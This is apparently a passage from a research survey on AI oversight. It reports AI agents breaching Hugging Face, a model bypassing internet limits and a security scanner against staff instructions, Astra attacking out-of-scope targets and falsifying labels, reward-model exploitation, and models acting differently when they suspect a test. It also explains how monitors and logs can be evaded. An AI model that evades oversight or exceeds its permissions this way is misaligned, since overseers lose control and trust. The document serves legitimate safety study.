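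The scale of the attack was harder to foresee than its target. The published account of May and June describes no case of hundreds of agents dividing the work of breaking into one company.

### Signs that only appeared in hindsight

OpenAI had some of the evidence, but nobody had yet looked for it. The clearest example comes from OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they weren't supposed to have, had risen sharply. An overseer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the rise. To see it in time, someone would have had to decide in advance to count the more serious kind separately.

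Hindsight also makes it easier to know what to search for. OpenAI acknowledges that knowing what happened helped it find similar behaviour in millions of earlier runs. Searching for agents that used internal servers as message boards would have been an obvious step by June but would have seemed an odd use of time in April.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accurately describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The same description also fits the agent that changed the time on a post, so an overseer can't use it to tell which misaligned agents will go on to attack another company.

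OpenAI now runs monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the theft of internal data on July 11, the alert would have come before the credentials appeared on the board. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff would have been expected to pause the tests unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

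An alert of this kind only has to detect the agents breaking out of their test environment, which they did days before reaching Hugging Face. It doesn't require knowing what the agents want or predicting which company they will attack. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company was testing an improved monitor on an incident it already knew about, and it gives no figure for how often the monitor would flag harmless runs. That figure matters because people have to act on the alerts. The alert on June 27 was genuine, and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but the run continued.

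## Does reading a model's reasoning or internal states improve prediction?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up monitors that read agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Reading a model's reasoning or activations is worthwhile only if it provides information that the actions don't.

Most experiments on reading a model's reasoning or internal states test whether the extra access helps an overseer classify something the model has already done, and fewer test whether it helps predict what the model will do next.

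### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why an overseer might learn something from a model's chain of thought. The model may need to write down its reasoning to finish the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

The need comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use what the network worked out for earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced the result. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it.

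If a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, the network can do 100 steps in a row before it has to write. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, therefore takes at least ten passes through the network, and the model uses the chain of thought it writes between passes as working memory.

This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, but they usually can, because models learn from human writing and mostly go on using words in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An overseer who reads a sentence like the second before the transfer goes through can predict the exact action and knows the reason for it.

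The argument only covers actions that take a lot of thought, and deleting a branch takes very little. Even on a hard task, the model may have to write down only harmless steps, and whatever makes the result dangerous may never appear. Korbak and colleagues also can't say how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their habit of doing so. A habit could disappear if, for example, a developer started rewarding shorter reasoning.

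### Comparing what monitors can see

OpenAI published a set of tests for this in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues, and several later studies have adopted it. One AI model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers vary what the monitor sees. It may get only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test:

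- In an intervention test, researchers change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to say whether the result has some property, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

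Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that end in the hinted answer when the hint is there, and $p_0$ the share when it isn't. The hint must then be responsible for at least a fraction

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers. If the monitor attributes a fraction $z$ of the hinted answers to the hint, its score is $z/R$, up to a maximum of 1. To take invented numbers, suppose the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Then $R$ is 75%, and a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers scores 0.8.

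*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has become better at detecting the hint's effect. If the hint caused exactly 75 of 100 hinted answers, the monitor's 60 flags might include all 25 answers that the hint didn't cause. The monitor would then have caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%.

The score can also be too low. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) averages it over every question on which the hint raised the success rate. With a limited number of runs per question, some of those rises will be due to chance, and the score falls when the monitor correctly reports no influence on those questions.

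A monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score on this measure. For Astra, OpenAI therefore multiplied the share of cases the monitor catches by the share of other runs it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cases and clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI reports that on these tests, monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and they generally do better still when the reasoning is longer. The tests also indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough on their own. Reasoning helps more when an honest model might have done the same thing. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers alone don't show whether it lacked the skill or held back.

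Some of these tests measure prediction. In the versions that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses, the monitor never sees the final answer. When a model reasons before answering, a monitor that infers the answer's properties from the reasoning is making a prediction, though only about the answer that follows. Intervention and process tests instead examine how the model reached its answer. None of the three types tests whether the reasoning in one task helps an overseer predict what the model will do in another.

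### Reasoning that is necessary but incomplete

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning is trustworthy when the model can't do without it. The tasks included diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. The researchers picked out cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning first, so it couldn't have settled on the answer in advance and then written a justification.

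The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

This is possible because a model can need text for one part of a task and not for another. It might have to write out a conversion of the laboratory values into familiar units, and then take account of the patient's sex in a single step as it names the disease. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of necessity:

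| Level | What the model needs text for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the particular thing the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | A long unbroken stretch of reasoning mainly about that thing |

Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. An earlier study by Scott Emmons and colleagues found that monitors did almost perfectly when models needed their chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues think those tasks very likely reached level 3, where they expect monitoring to work if the stretch is long enough. They haven't tested this yet.

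If they are right, an overseer should expect to read about an agent's plans more often than about its preferences. An agent trying to break into another company's servers has to work out how, which takes many steps of written reasoning. An agent that slightly prefers finishing quickly to checking with the user could act on that preference in a thousand sessions without mentioning it. Yet an overseer forecasting behaviour in new sessions would especially want to know about a preference that affects every session.

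Bürger and colleagues detected the influence of the patient's sex by running the same cases with that attribute removed and comparing the answers. In this experiment, an overseer could have learned something from the answers alone that the reasoning left out. But the method works for groups of runs and can't show whether sex influenced any one diagnosis. The four models came from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for misconduct, so the percentages may not apply to a leading model that is doing something wrong.

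### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect whatever the overseer cares about. Li and colleagues use two experiments to show why evidence for one property doesn't establish the other.

In the first experiment, three open-weight models analysed pieces of code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the open-weight models, the jury still gave the right label only 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three open-weight models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

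One of those analyses concerned a program that measures a piece of text, sets aside enough memory for two copies, and makes them. According to the model's analysis, a null character in the middle of the text would make the program underestimate the length, and the copies would overflow the memory. This is plausible but wrong, because a null character marks the end of a text in the programming language C. The measuring and copying functions all stop at the same null character, so nothing overflows. The jury accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it.

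The model's text may well have accurately described how it reached its conclusion. The jury failed because it couldn't tell that the conclusion was wrong, so more faithful reasoning wouldn't have helped. Stricter instructions didn't help either, because the jury then accepted almost no analyses. Two human reviewers did better with the same material. They agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them.

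In the second experiment, which used misleading hints, a monitor sorted all 22 test cases correctly. On one history question, a model gave the right answer about Pope Urban II until the researchers added that a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong one. The reasoning mentioned such endorsements in 73% of the cases that Li and colleagues examined. But a mention doesn't show that the endorsement influenced the model in the way the reasoning describes. The researchers' attempts to check this inside the model were inconclusive, so it is unknown whether the reasoning was faithful, even though the monitoring succeeded.

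How much faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer wants to predict. If a certain phrase nearly always comes before an agent deletes something it shouldn't, the phrase is a good warning sign even if it is unrelated to the cause. But an overseer who infers an agent's goals from its reasoning to predict its behaviour in a new setting needs that reasoning to be faithful.

Asking a model about its actions afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning or internal states. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or cheated. Even models that acknowledged actions the institute counted as cheating often said those actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

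### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. For most reasoning lengths, monitors that saw only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything did worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw only actions did better.

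Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less, or sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion could sway the answer to a health question. In both, Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification for an answer that the researchers' change had influenced. Bürger and colleagues found something similar with much smaller models.

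The models' wording also made a difference. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround for a restriction as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof that Astra was hiding anything.

The better results for monitors that saw only actions are partly real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them. On another, the difference came mostly from two mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

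OpenAI's explanation is that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers stopped it from reasoning in text, Astra could still complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Tests by UK AISI suggest that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person. Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that models therefore have to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

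Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew during reinforcement learning. Astra sometimes avoided detection when told to. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the increase in control.

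### The dispute over the cause

Many people outside the company doubted the part about architecture. Just before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs the same text through its layers more than once before writing the next token. Recurrent depth weakens the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into text. In the earlier example, a network that used its 100 layers twice could do 200 steps before writing, so the 1,000-step problem would take five rounds instead of ten.

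Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He and his colleagues had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. He worried most that companies would extend the technique until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) found that several experts were also more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself.

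OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to work through long problems in text. Some of the early critics welcomed the news. Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence. Pachocki says models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that this reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to supervise.

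*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, argues that greater capability explains only part of the decline, which was larger than earlier models would have suggested. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take a human about 30 minutes. The commentary puts the expected figure at five to nine minutes. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning, the opposite of what happened with Astra.

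The commentary also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide. This is weaker evidence, because in several of those tests the gap mostly closed once OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length. The 30-minute estimate is also uncertain, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The reversal since March is harder to explain away and suggests that something about the training changed, but it doesn't show what.

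*The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control over reasoning with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used. A rise in control therefore isn't a direct measure of lost monitorability.

Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle what caused the decline, because the two models differ in too many ways. Training two models that differed only in recurrent depth would be a much better test. If capability alone is responsible, overseers should expect each stronger model to reveal less, but developers could reverse a decline caused by a particular design or training method. OpenAI says that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misconduct.

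### How else oversight could degrade

A few months before Astra's release, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how overseers might lose access to what they can currently see. It draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations. It considers four things an overseer can read: activations, chains of thought, actions, and the messages that AI systems send one another. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that what current methods rely on will probably weaken before newer methods are ready to replace them.

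Some of these changes could happen unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues describe how rewarding answers for looking good might also change the reasoning behind them, because the same weights produce both. Showing the reasoning to users could also give developers commercial and legal reasons to train that reasoning to look respectable.

Losses could also combine. The Hugging Face agents' mistaken belief about the scorer appeared in both their reasoning and their messages, so an overseer had two chances to find it. Agents that reasoned and communicated in a form people couldn't read would remove both chances. UK AISI warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on.

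The experts whom UK AISI interviewed disagreed about several of the most important points, including whether reasoning in hidden internal states will replace reasoning in text, and whether watching actions, together with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it would be enough, overseers who could no longer read the chain of thought would lose much of their ability to explain an AI's behaviour but less of their ability to stop it.

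One possible replacement is to train models to support oversight, for example by being honest about what they have done. According to *Loss of oversight*, a post about the same research, most such methods are at an early stage, but many of the experts thought they could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. The experts also disagreed about whether that honesty would last outside training.

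All this rests largely on expert judgement, so it doesn't show how fast any of these losses will come. In at least one measured case, Astra, the loss came without the wholesale move to hidden reasoning that worried people most.

### Probes

An overseer who can't rely on what a model writes might read its activations instead. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a network. They collect activations from many examples, label each example by whether it has some property, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. A common kind of probe computes

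$$P(\text{property}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learns, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The probe adds up the weighted activations and turns the total into a probability.

In their study of security flaws, Li and colleagues trained probes of this kind to detect whether a model's analysis contained a certain step, such as identifying a flaw or tracing how data moved through the program. They fed the model its own earlier analyses and averaged its activations over the first 256 tokens of each. Given one analysis with the step and one without, the probes scored the one with the step higher between 84% and 98% of the time, depending on the step.

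Classifiers given only the text did about as well as the probes. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was no greater on the model's own analyses than on ones written by a different model, so the probes may simply have detected what the model was reading. In this experiment, the probes classified reasoning that already existed and gave an overseer no information beyond the text.

Researchers can also use a probe to design an experiment. Li and colleagues took the pattern their probe had learned for identifying a flaw and removed it from the model's activations in cases they hadn't used for training. This made the model stop identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before. This comes closer to prediction because the researchers found the pattern in some cases and tested the effect of removing it in others. But removing it changed the model's final verdicts only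 somewhat more often than removing random patterns did, so an overseer could not have forecast much from it.

OpenAI is considering activation-based monitors as one alternative to reading Astra's chain of thought. To show that such a monitor improves prediction, OpenAI would have to compare it with a monitor that reads the same model's text and actions. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the task was easy.

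### Tracing causes inside the model

A probe finds information in a network but doesn't show whether the network uses it. Circuit-style analysis is meant to trace which parts of the network produce a behaviour. One common method is activation patching, which copies some activations from one run of a model into another.

Li and colleagues used it on the misleading hints. They ran each question with and without the endorsement, then copied activations from the clean run into the hinted one. To measure the effect, they looked at the margin $m$ by which the model favoured the correct answer over the hinted one, and calculated how much of the lost margin the copied activations restored:

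$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Suppose the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it, and 1 after patching. The patch restores three of the six points lost, reversing half of the hint's effect. If patching one small part of the network reliably did this on questions where the hint had changed the answer, but not on others, that would be good evidence that the hint worked through that part.

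They found no such part. One scan of the network seemed to show a difference, but the result disappeared when they tested it on questions the scan hadn't used. The effect may be spread across the whole network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

An overseer who found the part responsible could learn something that isn't in any log. They might be able to predict whether a model would give in to an endorsement in a setting where nobody had tried one, by checking whether the same part became active. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that turning this kind of analysis into a practical tool for overseeing agents will take further breakthroughs.

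### Searching for a planted objective

Overseers rarely know in advance which property to look for, so a better test of internal access is whether it helps them discover a goal nobody has described to them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began exploiting others, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

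Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This is better evidence for prediction than the monitoring studies provide. Someone who knew that the model did whatever it thought reward models liked could have predicted the behaviours that training had not rewarded, while a list of the rewarded behaviours would have given them no particular reason to expect the rest.

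It is less clear how much the activations contributed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and testing the model's behaviour. Some also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into components that people can often label. All three teams had the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. One unsuccessful team is also too few to estimate how often audits without the weights or training data would fail.

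Marks and colleagues had also given the model one coherent objective for the teams to find. Ordinary training may produce something more like the Hugging Face agents' broad habit of exploring whatever they could reach, which auditors looking for a single hidden goal could easily miss.

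## Does watched behaviour carry over to new or unwatched situations?

An overseer's logs, transcripts and probes all come from past situations, but the forecasts that matter usually concern different ones. Suppose the coding agent has always asked before deleting shared branches, and its employer starts giving it overnight projects. The agent has never had to wait eight hours for a reply, and it may go ahead without one. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an overseer observed an AI and those the AI meets later. Bellot and colleagues proved that, after some shifts of this kind, a record of past behaviour can rule out little about what an AI will do.

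The record could also mislead if the agent asks permission only because it knows the company keeps a log. It would delete branches without asking on a server that had no log, even if the work were exactly the same. Trying the agent on a few overnight projects would expose a problem with late replies, but an agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched would pass any test it recognised.

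### What 99.9% coverage leaves out

Suppose a log captures 99.9% of an AI's 10 million actions, so that 10,000 go unseen. If $m_s$ is the rate of misconduct among the recorded actions and $m_u$ is the rate among the unrecorded ones, the total number of violations is

$$9{,}990{,}000\,m_s + 10{,}000\,m_u$$

The overseer can measure only $m_s$ from the log. If the gaps fall at random, for instance because the logging program sometimes crashes, the violation rates in the log and in the gaps should be about equal. An overseer who finds 999 violations in the log has measured a rate of one in 10,000, and should expect about one more in the gaps. If the log contains no violations, the 3/n bound puts the expected number in the gaps below 0.003.

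If the agent knows where the gaps in coverage are and acts on that knowledge, it could commit anywhere from zero to 10,000 hidden violations, and a clean log doesn't narrow that range. Raising coverage to 99.99% still allows up to 1,000.

High coverage protects against an agent that has to guess when it is being watched. Suppose, as an invented example, that 99.9% of an agent's 10 million actions are recorded, and that it misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is watching. If it recognises 90% of the gaps but also mistakes 1% of the recorded moments for gaps, it will commit 9,000 violations unseen and 99,900 on the record. To keep its violations out of the log, it would have to mistake fewer than about one recorded moment in 10 million for a gap. That would be very hard if the gaps were random, but easy if the agent knew that a particular server never kept logs.

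*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model working in a setting where data retention is sensitive. The model might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions there.

An overseer can check for violations among the actions that usually go unseen by secretly recording a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 contains no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 unseen actions. This works only if the agent doesn't notice the extra recording.

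### A model that kept going

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a changed situation. It describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI's staff began using the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

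In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It got past the restrictions on its internet access after about an hour of trying, whereas earlier models had given up at the same point.

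An overseer who read a log of the earlier models would have had reason to expect an agent to stop at a barrier like this, and short tests of the new model could have given the same impression. Ten thousand half-hour runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but only for the first half-hour of a run.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and got around a security scanner that blocked it. It explained its actions both to the user and in its reasoning. Its good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't seem to have come from knowing it was being watched, since it misbehaved openly under monitoring. OpenAI's explanation is that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does, and that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence isn't.

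OpenAI also found a more mundane cause, which was that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a session went on. A rule that reliably governed an agent's behaviour in the first hour might therefore have little effect by the tenth, even if the agent's goals had not changed. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

OpenAI turned past failures into new tests, and reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. An overseer needs this kind of comparison between test results and later behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. They missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor, such as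 an attempt to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason.

The replayed tasks came from known failures, so replaying them tests how well the safeguards catch familiar kinds of misconduct, but not how many unfamiliar kinds remain. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, but that covers only this model's use inside the company. Nine days before OpenAI published its account, agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

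The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model, but objected that the new safeguards mostly catch its attempts and do little to change its motive. He expects smarter models to find ways around restrictions that nobody has thought to test. This is a fair criticism of relying on tests built from past incidents. The motive may have changed, though, since OpenAI reports better conduct as well as better detection.

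### How often models recognise a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI tracked this during the training of o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't simply identifying every test as a test.

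Newer models make such remarks more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of them than for earlier models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%.

Models are less likely to suspect a test when they are given ordinary work. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the original sessions, the rate was 0.76%. Those sessions came from several models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even a good simulation can look somewhat artificial to a model. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring,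 was almost the same in real and simulated sessions.

To see how much awareness could distort a forecast, suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a fraction $a$ of runs, and the overseer finds misconduct in a fraction $m$ of all runs, the rate in runs without suspicion is

$$u = \frac{m}{1-a}$$

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it did so only when it didn't suspect a test, its rate in those unsuspecting runs depends on how many there were. If it suspected a test in half of the 10,000 runs, the rate would be 0.34%, still far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 out of 100. But if it suspected a test in 99% of them, the rate would be 17%. Apollo concluded that, because Astra suspected tests so often and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or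 against Astra's alignment.

### Awareness that a model doesn't write down

A model may recognise tests much more often than it mentions them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the activations of six open-weight models to compute a score meant to separate tests from ordinary use. Given a prompt from an honesty test and one from a real user, the score from the best layer ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

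Prompts with the most test-like scores were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of the score may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and real chats, so a high score doesn't prove that a model believed it was in a test. Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while doing the original task.

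A model can also act on awareness of being tested without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models that had learned to use type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often in settings that looked like tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still had a gap of 7.0% between test-like and deployment-like settings, and a smaller model had a gap of 65.3%. These models had been specially trained to behave this way, so the experiment shows that unspoken awareness can affect behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does.

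OpenAI faced the same problem with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2% at the end of ability training to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to determine which had happened.

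### Changing what a model believes

Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't can be misleading, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones most likely to elicit misconduct. A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only whether the model believes it is a test.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. For one task, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The models then mentioned evaluation more often, and their bias fell greatly. The sentence may have worked partly by reminding them to be careful. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models had silently assumed all along that they were being tested, because the sentence would then have given them no new information.

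Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations associated with an idea. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more.

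Anthropic found a smaller effect in a later model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse rose, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

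Anthropic offered two explanations for the result with Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with a real criminal. The overseer should raise its forecast of how often the model will help with misuse only if the first explanation is right. Checking how often the model wonders whether it is being tested during real attempts at misuse would help determine which explanation is right.

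Another weakness of steering as evidence is that it can change more than the intended belief. When Heidari and colleagues steered strongly enough, one of their models returned empty answers. A small rise in misconduct after steering might therefore come from a general loss of judgement, so researchers need to compare it with the effect of steering with random patterns of the same strength.

Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks developers are observing its answers. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that remarks about being in a test had limited influence on models' behaviour. Anthropic says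 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. The difference was 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra's written awareness of being tested therefore can't explain its better record, though unwritten awareness might.

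So recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and a clean record may still be informative even if the model knew it was being tested. But the effect of recognising a test varies so much between models and kinds of misconduct that a result for one model is a poor guide to how much to adjust another model's record.

### When suspicion makes a model behave worse

People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use, but it may also behave worse if it decides that its actions won't have real consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models which detect a test sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests for this reason.

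A model's behaviour can also depend on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in responses where it thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than in those where it thought someone was testing its boundaries. A researcher who suppressed both kinds of awareness at once might see little change in average compliance, even if each kind had a large effect in opposite directions.

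A model might also misbehave to please researchers who seem to want it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening activation patterns linked to sycophancy raised one open-weight model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming. Misbehaviour meant to please researchers would be a poor guide to what the model does when no researcher is involved.

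UK AISI ran into this difficulty when it tested Astra for OpenAI. It put the model in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, it did so in only 2 of 500. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, sometimes after correctly spotting mistakes in the simulation.

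If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are weak evidence of how it would act on real systems. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. To forecast what a model that makes this mistake will do, an overseer needs to know how often it recognises a test and how often it mistakes reality for one.

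Making a test scenario more realistic won't always keep a model from realizing it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task itself was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, according to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), because many of the dangers that testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model therefore has good reason to think that such a task is a test. In UK AISI's interviews, experts disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence.

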